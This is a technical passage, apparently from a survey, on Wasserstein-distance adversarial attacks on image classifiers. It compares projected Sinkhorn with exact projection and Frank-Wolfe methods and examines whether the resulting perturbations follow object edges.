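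$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j},\qquad z_j=w_j-\gamma\beta_j .$$

The middle factor gets smaller with distance, and faster when transport is expensive. The outer two rescale the rows and columns. For an MNIST digit, the algorithm now has to find 784 + 784 + 1 = 1,569 numbers. It does so by repeating three updates:

1. Rescale the rows, so that the mass leaving each pixel equals the mass it holds:
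$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1+\beta_j}.$$
2. Rescale the columns, so that the mass arriving at each pixel equals $z_j$. Since $z_j$ itself depends on $\beta_j$, this takes the Lambert function $\mathcal{L}$, which returns the number $t$ for which $te^t$ equals its input:
$$\beta_j\leftarrow\frac{w_j}{\gamma}-\mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,e^{w_j/\gamma}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i-\psi C_{ij}-1}\Big).$$
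3. Adjust the price of transport by a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the dual objective to estimate where its maximum lies:
$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+t\,\frac{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon}{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2}.$$

If the current plan costs more than the budget, the third update raises the price, and if it costs less, the price falls. The factor $t$ starts at 1, and the algorithm halves it until the new price is not negative. (Anyone implementing this should follow the algorithm listing in the 2019 paper, because the first update as printed in the main text lacks the $\log x_i$ and a minus sign.)

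The unknowns are now few, but without the 5 by 5 windows every update would still sum over all pairs of pixels. The windows limit each pixel to 25 destinations, which cuts the sums for a digit from 614,656 terms to 19,600 and makes the work grow in proportion to the number of pixels instead of its square. On CIFAR-10, the projection typically converged in 30 to 40 rounds, each taking about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images on one graphics card.

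With this projection, Wong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. A radius of 0.01 fooled it on a quarter of the images. On MNIST, a radius of 0.5 fooled an ordinary classifier on half of the digits, and a radius of 1 fooled it on 94%. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification, which many regard as an easy way to defeat attacks on MNIST, helped only slightly.

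They also varied the regularisation weight. Larger weights blurred the images and increased the radius at which the attack succeeded. At weights of 0.1 and 1, the blur was so severe that the attack found no adversarial examples. The weights in the main experiments were small enough to avoid this, but they still introduced a large error.

### The error in the approximate projection

Even a regularisation weight of 1/1000 matters, because the squared-distance term is tiny. Suppose a digit has the mass of 100 white pixels, so each white pixel holds 0.01 after scaling. Moving all the mass of one white pixel into a black neighbour changes the squared-distance term by 0.0001. Spreading every pixel's mass evenly over its 25 destinations, instead of leaving it in place, lowers the regularisation term by log 25, or about 3.2, which is 0.0032 after weighting.

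When the point to project is the original image itself, the correct projection moves no mass. But if a white pixel can send mass to one black neighbour, the regularised solution sends 11% of the pixel's mass there. If the other 24 pixels in its window are all black, 36% of its mass leaves.

Wu and colleagues measured the error on a pair of random 20 by 20 images separated by a Wasserstein distance of 0.797. They projected one image onto balls around the other and used a linear program to compute the result's actual distance from the centre. With a radius of 0.5, a correct projection ends on the boundary, at a distance of 0.5. With a radius of 1, the image is already inside the ball, so a correct projection leaves it at 0.797.

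| Method | Distance from centre, radius 0.5 | Distance from centre, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| projected Sinkhorn, weight 1/1000 | 0.267 | 0.356 |
| projected Sinkhorn, weight 1/5000 | 0.402 | 0.498 |
| projected Sinkhorn, weight 1/10,000 | 0.437 | 0.555 |
| correct answer | 0.500 | 0.797 |

Lighter regularisation brings the result closer to the correct one but takes more rounds of computation. At a radius of 0.5, going from the heaviest weight to the lightest raised the number of rounds from 28 to 205, and at a weight of 1/20,000 the computation failed numerically. Larger images need even lighter regularisation, because the entropy term can grow with the number of pixels.

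The last column matters most for the attack, because projected Sinkhorn moves an already legal image back towards the original when it should leave it unchanged. If the gradient steps are small, each projection undoes the previous step's progress. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the 2019 attack barely reduced accuracy with step sizes of 0.01 and below, and made erratic progress at 0.1 and 1. Large steps presumably help because they put $w$ far from the original image, where the squared-distance term is big enough to outweigh the regularisation.

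As a result, the 2019 attack leaves most of the allowed distance unused. On the first 100 MNIST test digits, with a radius of 0.5, its adversarial images were on average only 0.11 from their originals. With exact projection, the average was 0.44, after a correction that keeps pixels in range. The approximation never puts an image outside the ball, so it doesn't invalidate the 2019 attack's successes. But accuracy measured with it is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy at the same radius, which can be far lower.

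### Larger steps, and a limit on each pixel

Hu and colleagues kept the regularised projection but changed the step before it. The 2019 attack takes the L-infinity step, which uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so good and mediocre destinations for mass receive the same increase. Hu and colleagues instead step along the gradient itself, which is steepest ascent in the L-2 norm.

They also made the steps much larger. Their step size of 0.06 lets a single pixel change by 6% of the image's total mass. For a digit with the mass of 100 white pixels, that is six times the mass of a white pixel, so the projection undoes most of the step. At radii below 0.12 they reduce the step to half the radius, because a larger step would only slow convergence. Steps above 0.08 cause numerical problems in the projection.

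To separate the two changes, they attacked the classifiers that Wong and colleagues had hardened by adversarial training. The radii here are multiplied by the number of pixels, and the last three columns give accuracy under attack, in percent:

| Dataset | Radius × pixels | 2019 attack | Larger steps | Larger steps along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 94 | 88 | 39 |
| MNIST | 200 | 91 | 69 | 8 |
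| MNIST | 500 | 83 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 82 | 55 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 81 | 23 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 80 | 1 | 1 |

Which change matters more depends on the radius. On MNIST at a radius of 100, larger steps alone reduce accuracy by 6 points and the new direction reduces it by another 49, because an attacker with a small budget has to choose the right pixels. At 500, the larger steps account for nearly all of the reduction, because an attacker with a large budget mainly has to avoid wasting it.

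A stronger attack exposed a second problem. The 2019 projection lets pixels exceed the maximum brightness, and the code then clips them, which removes mass and can put the image outside the ball. Take the row (0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0.5), and let the attacker move the mass of pixel 1 into pixel 2, giving (0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0.5). With each image scaled to a total mass of 1, as the 2019 definition requires, the Wasserstein distance between the two is 0.25. Clipping gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0.5), and the distance from the original rises to 0.5. Clipping removed a quarter of the total mass, all of it near the left end, so pixel 5 now holds a third of the total instead of a quarter. To match that, some mass has to move across the whole row.

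According to Hu and colleagues, the 2019 attack often used less than half its budget, so clipping rarely pushed the image outside the ball. When they combined the original projection with their stronger steps, clipping put images over budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases.

Their remedy is to build the limit into the projection. On the scale where the original's mass is 1, let $r$ be the value of a white pixel. The added condition is $z_j\le r$ for every pixel, and it brings a fourth kind of dual variable, $\phi_j$, which acts as a price on overfilling pixel $j$:

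$$\phi_j\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \frac{w_j-r}{\gamma}-\beta_j\Big),\qquad z_j=w_j-\gamma(\beta_j+\phi_j).$$

For a pixel below the limit, $\phi_j$ is zero and nothing changes. For any other pixel, substituting the first formula into the second gives $z_j=r$. The algorithm stops only when the plan's cost is within 1% of the budget and the total mass is within 0.01 of 1.

This constrained Sinkhorn iteration needs more rounds than the original, and attacking the MNIST test set took 78 minutes instead of 34. Starting each projection from the previous one's dual variables reduced that to 38 minutes. The average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST classifier was 0.443 with the 2019 attack. Adding the pixel limit raised it slightly to 0.460, as expected from a stricter rule. Using the new steps as well reduced it to 0.135.

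### Searching over transport plans

Wu and colleagues removed the approximation instead of working around it. They treat the transport plan as the unknown:

$$\max_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \ell\Big(\sum_i\Pi_{i\cdot}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta ,$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss and the sum inside it gives the column totals, which are the pixels of the new image. This is the linear program for the best change under a linear loss, with the network's real loss in its place. It allows the same images as before (apart from the pixel range), but the conditions are simpler, because the columns no longer have to match a separate image $z$. The gradient is simple too. An extra unit of mass arriving at pixel $j$ has the same effect wherever it came from, so every entry in column $j$ has the gradient of that pixel.

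Projected gradient descent now takes a step in the space of plans. The resulting table $G$ usually breaks the conditions for a legal plan, so the method then has to find the nearest legal plan to $G$. The remaining conditions are that each row is non-negative with the right total, and that the whole plan is within budget. Each is easy to enforce alone. Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto the set of tables that meet one condition and then onto the set that meets the other, with a correction each time. On a 100 by 100 table, it needed a few hundred rounds before it began to converge steadily.

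Their final method, dual projection, searches for a single number, the transport penalty $\psi$. For each candidate $\psi$, the method subtracts $\psi C_{ij}$ from every entry of $G$, then restores each row's total by subtracting the same constant from all its entries and setting any negative results to zero. If the resulting plan's transport cost is above the budget, $\psi$ was too low. If it is below the budget, $\psi$ was too high, unless it is already zero. Bisection quickly finds the right value by repeatedly halving the interval between a $\psi$ that is too low and one that is too high.

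Suppose a pixel holds 0.5 of mass, which it can keep, send one pixel away or send two pixels away. The gradient step has changed its row of the transport plan to (0.4, 0.3, 0.4), and its transport cost may be at most 0.3.

| Price | After subtracting the price | After restoring the total of 0.5 | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.1, 0) | (0.4, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
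| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 |

A Lagrange multiplier of 0 is too low and 0.2 is too high, and the midpoint, 0.1, meets the budget exactly. In a real image all the rows share one multiplier, so the bisection also determines how to divide the budget among the pixels.

Wu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier for the transport constraint, above which no mass would move, so the bisection search starts from a finite interval. In practice the interval was 2 to 3 wide, and 15 halvings narrowed it to about 0.0001. They recommend using the upper end of the final interval, where the transport plan is certain to satisfy the constraint.

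Even with exact projection, projected gradient descent can stop at one of the many local peaks in a network's loss. The attack therefore still gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, though a much tighter one.

### Frank-Wolfe and its small dose of regularisation

The second attack of Wu and colleagues avoids projection. At each step, Frank-Wolfe solves the linear program for the best plan $\hat\Pi$ and moves part of the way towards it:

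$$\Pi^{(t+1)}=(1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)}+\eta_t\,\hat\Pi,\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{t+1}.$$

A weighted average of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the search never leaves the allowed set. The share $\eta_t$ shrinks on a fixed schedule, so the attacker doesn't have to tune a step size.

The hard part is finding $\hat\Pi$, and a multiplier $\psi$ on the transport cost also helps here. Let $H_{ij}$ be minus the gradient at pixel $j$. Once $\psi$ is known, each pixel $i$ sends its mass to the destination $j$ where $H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij}$ is lowest. But at the correct $\psi$, destinations can tie. In the two-pixel example, with a white pixel next to a black one and a budget of half a unit, suppose that $H=1$ for staying and $H=-1$ for moving. The correct $\psi$ is 2, since $-1+2=1$. Every split of the mass is then equally good, but only an even split uses exactly the budget. If rounding error makes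 $\psi$ slightly too low, all the mass moves and uses twice the budget, and if it makes $\psi$ slightly too high, nothing moves.

A little entropic regularisation breaks the tie. With the added term, each pixel divides its mass by a softmin, a smooth version of choosing the lowest value:

$$\hat\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}} .$$

With the weight of 0.001 that Wu and colleagues use, half of the white pixel's mass moves when the multiplier on transport cost is 2, 73% when it is 1.999 and 27% when it is 2.001. The plan's transport cost now changes smoothly with the multiplier, so bisection can find the multiplier at which the cost equals the budget. Newton's method should be faster, but it failed to converge in some cases because the smoothed problem still has nearly sharp corners.

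An entropy weight of about 0.001 seriously distorted the results of projected Sinkhorn but is harmless in Frank-Wolfe, because the two methods weigh the entropy term against quantities of different sizes. Frank-Wolfe uses gradients scaled to a maximum of 1, while projected Sinkhorn uses squared pixel changes that may be as small as 0.0001. For linear problems like the one in Frank-Wolfe, the error also shrinks exponentially as the weight falls, and a lighter weight does not slow the algorithm down. A heavy weight would still distort the result, and when Wu and colleagues raised it far enough, the perturbations began to follow shapes in the image.

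Both new methods are generally faster than projected Sinkhorn. On one type of graphics card, a round of dual projection took a seventh to a fifth of the time of a projected Sinkhorn round on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half on ImageNet. A round of the Frank-Wolfe solver was two to three times faster than a round of dual projection. Projected Sinkhorn is slower partly because it has to compute the Lambert function, which requires a root-finding procedure and took up about 30% of each round. On another card, however, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per round than dual projection on ImageNet. Projected Sinkhorn also needed more rounds, typically 33 to 120, compared with 15 for the new methods.

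Recording only the net flow of mass between adjacent pixels, as Levine and Feizi did for their defence, reduces the number of variables further. This works for the city-block distance because any move then breaks up into single horizontal and vertical steps of the same total length. An MNIST digit has 1,512 such flows, and the Wasserstein ball becomes an L-1 ball in the space of flows. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) ran projected gradient descent in this space in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*. With both attacks limited to 30 steps, their attack was about 160 times faster than the 2019 attack, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large. They describe these as first experiments, and compared their method only with the 2019 attack. Their projection also keeps pixels from going below black, but not from exceeding white.

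### Attack strength on ordinary classifiers

Wu and colleagues ran their two attacks and projected Sinkhorn on the same classifiers: the networks from the 2019 paper for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a standard 50-layer network for ImageNet. They tried projected Sinkhorn with two weights on each dataset, the smaller of which was close to causing numerical failure. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the radius at the top of each column.

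| Attack | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.005 | ImageNet, 0.001 | ImageNet, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9 | 98.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| projected Sinkhorn, heavier weight | 96.5 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 85.7 | 68.0 | 52.4 |
| projected Sinkhorn, lighter weight | 95.2 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| PGD with exact projection | 63.4 | 1.4 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
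| Frank-Wolfe | 67.5 | 2.2 | 33.5 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison, 3.4% against 65.6%, understates the gap because it runs projected Sinkhorn with a smaller weight than the 2019 paper used. With the original weight of 1/3000, accuracy was still 85.7%. The 2019 attack needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce this network's accuracy to 3%, and exact projection achieved nearly the same at a twentieth of that radius.

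The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so a one-point difference between the two new attacks is a single image. Some of the projected Sinkhorn figures, such as 38.1%, can't be counts out of 100. The exact values are rough, but the drop from 72% to below 10% is far too large to be due to chance.

Exact projection is slightly stronger than Frank-Wolfe on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because Frank-Wolfe's linear step is still approximate and because they did not tune its fixed schedule. The gap is small compared with the lead both methods have over projected Sinkhorn. Two quite different algorithms therefore perform similarly without the poor projection, which is good evidence that the projection was what weakened the 2019 attack.

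### Correcting pixels that exceed the range

The accuracies for the two new attacks include a correction because they ignore the limit on pixel brightness while searching. On 100 MNIST digits, exact projection produced a pixel of 4.1. The 2019 attack exceeded the limit by less on the same digits, with a brightest pixel of 1.47 and at most 3.6% of an image's mass above white, but it also moved far less mass.

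Wu and colleagues don't clip the image. They replace the finished plan with the nearest one that meets the earlier conditions and also delivers no more than one unit of mass to any pixel. This capacity-constrained projection has a penalty on transport, as before, and a penalty on each destination pixel, which rises when the pixel is overfull. The algorithm alternates between bisection on the transport penalty and 10 or 20 gradient steps on the pixel penalties. It needs a few hundred alternations before pixels obey the limit to about three decimal places, which is too slow to repeat at every step of the attack, so they apply the projection once, at the end.

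The corrected images are legal but less effective. The table gives accuracy under PGD with exact projection, in percent:

| Dataset and radius | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The correction weakens the attack most on MNIST, because the strokes are already near white and have little room for more mass. The excess has to go elsewhere, and the correction moves it by the nearest valid plan, without regard to the classifier's loss. The L-1 perturbations that Shirian and colleagues clipped after the search lost strength for the same reason. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the correction even made Frank-Wolfe weaker as its budget grew, with accuracy rising from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. A larger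 ball contains every image in the smaller one, so that increase can only come from the method.

Projected Sinkhorn received no such correction, because Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to apply one. The accuracies reported for it therefore include some images that violate the constraints, and a fair test would probably have made the attack look even weaker.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues' attack enforces the pixel limit during the search but uses a regularised projection. Neither paper tests the other's attack, but a rough comparison is possible on MNIST because the average radius needed to fool a classifier equals the area under its curve of accuracy against radius. Joining the corrected figures for exact projection with straight lines gives an average radius of about 0.13, compared with the 0.135 that Hu and colleagues report for an ordinary MNIST classifier. The attacks therefore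 seem about equally strong on digits, although the estimate uses only a handful of radii and the two networks may differ.

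## Do the perturbations follow object boundaries?

A perturbation can follow an object in three senses. It can resemble the edges in the image, whether or not they belong to the object, it can fall on the object and not the background, or it can change the features the classifier uses to recognise the object. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a perturbation that faintly outlines a dog, a fence and the horizon resembles the image's edges but doesn't single out the dog. If the perturbation changes only one pixel on the dog's nose, it falls on the object without tracing any edges.

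Wong and colleagues wrote that their perturbations have "inherent structure reflecting the actual image itself", which is a claim about how the perturbations look. Their MNIST comparison with an L-infinity attack also touched on where the perturbations fall. They did not test whether the structure they saw was what fooled the classifier.

### The pictures on each side

The 2019 evidence consists of pictures. The MNIST comparison is weak evidence because the black background keeps any Wasserstein perturbation close to the strokes. The CIFAR-10 pictures matter more because most photographs have mass everywhere. Wong and colleagues show one photograph from each of the ten classes and the perturbation that fooled an ordinary network, and they observe that the perturbations still reflect the content of the images.

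The pictures of the perturbations magnify faint changes. Their colour scale runs from −0.165 to +0.165, where 0.165 is the largest change at any pixel, summed over red, green and blue. That averages 0.055 per channel, or about 14 of the 255 brightness steps. Summing the channels also makes outlines more prominent, because at an edge between light and dark all three channels usually change in the same direction and their changes add up, whereas unrelated changes partly cancel.

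Wu and colleagues replied with their own pictures of perturbations, at a radius of 0.2 on MNIST, 0.002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on ImageNet. Their exact projection and Frank-Wolfe with its usual regularisation weight of 0.001 both changed a few scattered pixels and showed no shapes. When they raised the Frank-Wolfe weight step by step, the shapes came back at 10, including dog faces visible on zooming in on the ImageNet perturbations.

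This is better evidence than a comparison of two different attacks, because the optimiser and the budget stay the same and only the regularisation changes. Wu and colleagues explain that strong regularisation makes every pixel spread its mass over its neighbours. These transfers cancel out where neighbouring pixels are equally bright, but where brightness differs, mass flows from the bright side to the dark side, so the perturbation traces the edge.

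### Why strong regularisation draws edges

The softmin formula for the Frank-Wolfe plan makes this explanation precise. Pixel $i$ divides its mass among its possible destinations $j$ in proportion to

$$e^{-H_{ij}/\gamma}\; e^{-\psi C_{ij}/\gamma}.$$

The network affects only the left-hand factor, through $H_{ij}$, which is minus the gradient at pixel $j$. The attack scales the gradient to a maximum of 1, so $H_{ij}$ lies between −1 and 1. At a regularisation weight of $\gamma=10$, the factor lies between $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$ and $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$, so the network can make one destination at most $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ times as attractive as another at the same distance. The difference is usually much smaller, because most gradient entries are far smaller than the largest. At $\gamma=0.001$, a gradient difference of 0.01 changes the ratio by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

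When the network has almost no influence, where the mass goes depends on distance, and every pixel spreads its mass in the same pattern. This blurs the image, and the perturbation is the blurred image minus the original.

Suppose each pixel sends a small share $q$ of its mass to each of its four direct neighbours and keeps the rest. (A tight budget leaves very little for pixels farther away.) The change at a pixel of brightness $x$ is

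$$\Delta = q\,\big(x_{\text{up}}+x_{\text{down}}+x_{\text{left}}+x_{\text{right}}-4x\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the discrete Laplacian, a standard filter for finding edges. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) shows it as a small grid with −4 in the centre and 1 on each of the four sides. It gives zero where the brightness is constant, and also where the brightness changes at a steady rate, because a pixel's darker and lighter neighbours then balance.

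For example, if each pixel in a single row keeps a third of its mass and sends a third to each neighbour, its new value is the average of its own value and its two neighbours' values. The two end pixels instead keep the share that would leave the row.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| after averaging | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
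| change | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The change marks the edge and nothing else, and no classifier took part in the calculation.

The row also shows how a blur wastes the budget. The plan moves mass back and forth across every gap, for a total transport cost of 1.67, or 0.56 per unit of mass. But the resulting image differs from the original only by 0.2 units of mass moved across one gap, so its true Wasserstein distance is 0.067, less than an eighth of the plan's cost per unit of mass. This probably accounts for part of the budget that the 2019 attack leaves unused.

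At the radii used for the photographs, these outlines are extremely faint. Within a radius of 0.002, a plan that is nearly a fixed blur can move only about 0.05% of each pixel's mass to each direct neighbour. An edge between brightness 0.2 and 0.8 then changes by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one of the 255 brightness steps. Even a white pixel surrounded by black loses only about half a step. Wu and colleagues stretch each perturbation to fill the range from black to white before displaying it, which makes the shapes visible. With the same radius, the exact attack moves the entire mass of a few pixels, so its largest changes are over a thousand times as big.

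### The step size matters as much as the weight

The 2019 attack used weights far below 10, so the calculation for Frank-Wolfe does not directly apply to it. But after enough steps, projected Sinkhorn produces a plan of the same form.

Write $\eta$ for the size of the 2019 attack's step and $s_j$ for the sign of the gradient at pixel $j$. The projection turns the image $w$ after the step into $z_j=w_j-\gamma\beta_j$, with dual variables $\beta_j$. Suppose the attack has settled, so that each projection exactly undoes the step before it. Then $w_j=z_j+\eta s_j$, which gives $\beta_j=\eta s_j/\gamma$, and the plan is proportional to

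$$e^{\eta s_j/\gamma}\;e^{-\psi C_{ij}}.$$

This is the softmin plan with the sign of the gradient in place of the gradient and $\gamma/\eta$ in place of $\gamma$, so making the steps ten times smaller has the same effect as making the regularisation ten times stronger.

The step $\eta$ has to be on the scale where the whole image sums to 1. Wu and colleagues report that the 2019 experiments used a step of 0.1. Hu and colleagues strengthened the attack by using much larger steps, which were 0.06 on the rescaled image, so the 0.1 must refer to ordinary pixel brightness before rescaling. For a digit with the mass of 100 white pixels, a step of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after rescaling. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of average brightness 0.5, whose 3,072 values sum to 1,536, it becomes 0.000065. The table gives the equivalent Frank-Wolfe weight and the largest factor by which the network can favour one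 destination over another.

| | Step of 0.1 | Step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, weight 1/1000 | equivalent to 1, factor 7.4 | equivalent to 10, factor 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, weight 1/3000 | equivalent to 5, factor 1.5 | equivalent to 51, factor 1.04 |

These figures are rough, because the 2019 attack raises its radius every ten steps and may stop before it settles. But they explain why Wu and colleagues, to show shapes with projected Sinkhorn in the reply, departed from the 2019 paper's settings by reducing the step size to 0.01 and running 1,000 steps. They report that with a step size of 0.1 the perturbations were often blurry and did not necessarily show clear shapes, though they were still much denser than those of the exact attack. They add that their normalisation differed slightly from the 2019 paper's, which might account for small differences between the two sets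 of pictures.

We can estimate how clearly object outlines should show in the perturbation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have brightness 0.5 and their gradients have opposite signs. With a step of 0.1, the network multiplies the flow in one direction by about 1.5 and divides the flow in the other direction by the same factor. The net flow is $0.40q$, where $q$ is the share of its brightness that each pixel would send to the other without the network. Blurring alone produces a net flow of $0.6q$ across an edge between pixels at 0.2 and 0.8, so the network's texture and the outlines are about equally strong. With a step of 0.01, the texture falls to $0.04q$ and the outlines are 15 times as strong.

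The 2019 pictures of perturbations for photographs therefore probably mix outlines from the blur with a fine texture from the network. Adding the three colour channels would have made the outlines easier to see. By the same estimate, the network has much more influence on MNIST, with a factor of 7.4 at the original step. The black background is enough to explain why the perturbation resembles the digit there, and by this estimate blurring is not the main reason.

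### Blurred digits do not fool the classifier

The outlines are an artefact of the blur, but they could still confuse the classifier, in which case the 2019 attack would be exploiting edges, even if by accident. Wong and colleagues' regularisation sweep on MNIST tests this, though they ran it for another purpose.

The researchers tried weights of 1/1000, 1/500, 1/100, 0.1 and 1, each with five orders of the Wasserstein distance. (At order 2, a move of two pixels is penalized four times as much as a move of one.) The attack found no adversarial examples at 0.1 or 1, and at 1/100 it failed for almost every order. Higher orders made the images look blockier and offset some of the blurring at large weights, presumably because they penalized long moves so strongly.

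On a digit, with the usual step of 0.1, a weight of 1/100 is equivalent to a Frank-Wolfe weight of 10, the weight at which shapes appeared in the other experiment. So the attack stops working at about the point where its plan becomes a nearly fixed blur. The classifier still recognises a blurred digit, so any success the 2019 attack had at lighter weights must have come mainly from the part of the plan that followed the network's gradient, which strong regularisation suppresses.

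Photographs might be different, and nobody has published a sweep like this for them. Warnecke and Rieck give some reason for caution. They trained a single 3 by 3 filter against a network, then added its output to new images without computing gradients for them. The trained filter has a negative centre, positive sides and negative corners, resembling a known combination of smoothing and the Laplacian. Adding its output changed the predictions of ImageNet networks on 30% to 80% of images. A pattern computed from a photograph's own local contrasts can therefore fool a network.

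However, it has to be strong. Warnecke and Rieck report a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, which allows a typical change of up to a tenth of the brightness range. The outlines at a Wasserstein radius of 0.002 are hundreds of times fainter. They also found that plain blurring filters cause some errors but do worse than the trained filter at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

### What survives on digits and on photographs

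On MNIST, Wasserstein perturbations fall on or beside the digit with any of these algorithms. When computed exactly, however, they no longer resemble the digit's shape and alter only a few pixels among the strokes.

It is less clear whether the perturbations change what the model uses to recognise a digit. Wong and colleagues show an attack on a 5 for each of four models. Three models classified the attacked image as an 8 and one classified it as a 6, and a person could turn a 5 into either digit by closing gaps. This suggests that the attack changed something relevant to the digit's identity, but it is one example, and a large enough perturbation budget will do this under any threat model. Wu notes that in one example in his thesis, the L-infinity, L-2 and Wasserstein images all seem to have changed their meaning for a human viewer too.

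The evidence no longer supports the claim that outlines in perturbations of photographs are a property of Wasserstein attacks. The outlines appear when the regularisation is strong and disappear when it is weak, and a blur without any classifier also produces them. There is no good evidence either way on whether exact perturbations concentrate on the object more than the background. The pictures also do not show whether exact perturbations change the features that identify the object. These perturbations fool the classifier, so they must change something it relies on, but that could be part of the background, such as the texture of a wall.

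The reply also relies on selected pictures. It stretches each perturbation to the full brightness range, so when a few pixels have changed a lot, they set the scale and the rest turn a uniform grey. This would hide a faint outline, although the exact algorithm would not be expected to produce one. The radii are also so small that the perturbation almost has to be either sparse or extremely faint. The 2019 attack on CIFAR-10 could use a radius of up to 0.53. An exact attack with a radius that large would have to change far more pixels, and Wu and colleagues do not show what it would look like.

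Perturbations may also follow edges for reasons other than strong regularisation. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) describes an attack that uses the curvature of the loss, and reports that most of its changes lie on the edges of objects. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) describes an attack that alters an image's features inside a generative network, and reports that both its L-2 and Wasserstein versions concentrate their changes around edges. The Wasserstein distance therefore can't be the cause. In both papers, the observation again comes from looking at pictures.

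### Measuring the overlap

Neither side of the dispute measured how far its perturbations overlap with edges or objects, and no later study of Wasserstein attacks seems to have done so. The nearest measurement concerns other attacks. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, compared an attack that penalises the L-2 size of the change with one that penalises its LPIPS score, the learned measure of visual similarity. They used segmentation networks to estimate the probability $o_i$ that pixel $i$ belongs to the main object, and computed

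$$\text{F2B}=\frac{\sum_i|\Delta_i|\,o_i\,\big/\sum_i o_i}{\sum_i|\Delta_i|\,(1-o_i)\,\big/\sum_i(1-o_i)}.$$

This is the average change on the object divided by the average change on the background. A value of 1 means the perturbation changes both equally on average, whatever the size of the object.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| L-2 | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| LPIPS | 1.42 | 1.06 |

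The L-2 attack, whose budget does not depend on pixel positions, already changes the object 69% more strongly than the background on CIFAR-10. A Wasserstein attack would have to score well above that to suggest that its budget makes perturbations follow objects. The lower scores on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, might reflect different photographs or less certain masks. A mask that gives every pixel a probability of 0.5 gives a score of exactly 1 for any perturbation.

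Averaging ratios over images also inflates the result. If one image scores 2 and another 0.5, the preferences are equal and opposite, yet the mean is 1.25. An average of 1.06 may therefore indicate no preference. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would avoid this.

A test for Wasserstein attacks would first need a mask made independently of the classifier. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses two kinds. One predicts where people would look and counts a pixel as foreground if its score is above the midpoint between the image's lowest and highest scores. This works for any kind of object, but the region may not end at the object's outline. The other uses semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with the thing it belongs to, and keeps the pixels of the object of interest. Only segmentation gives a boundary accurate enough to test whether changes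 lie along it. An ordinary edge map can't replace it, because it also includes the edges of details such as bricks and blades of grass. Comparing how well a perturbation matches the segmentation boundary and the edge map would show whether it follows object outlines or just contrast.

The most important control is to run the same attack on the same image with the same budget, but replace the network's gradient with one unrelated to the image. Random noise would do, although a gradient computed for a different photograph is better because it has realistic spatial patterns. Any overlap that remains between the perturbation and the object boundaries comes from the image and the algorithm.

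Random gradients should give a score near 1 for an L-2 attack, but often won't for a Wasserstein attack. Suppose the object has brightness 0.8 and the background 0.2, and an exact attack with random gradients empties equally many pixels in each. Emptied pixels change by 0.8 on the object and 0.2 on the background, so the score is about 4, even though the random gradients contain no information about the object. A black background raises the score further. With a regularisation weight of 10, real and random gradients should produce almost the same picture, which would confirm the blurring explanation more directly than anything published so far.

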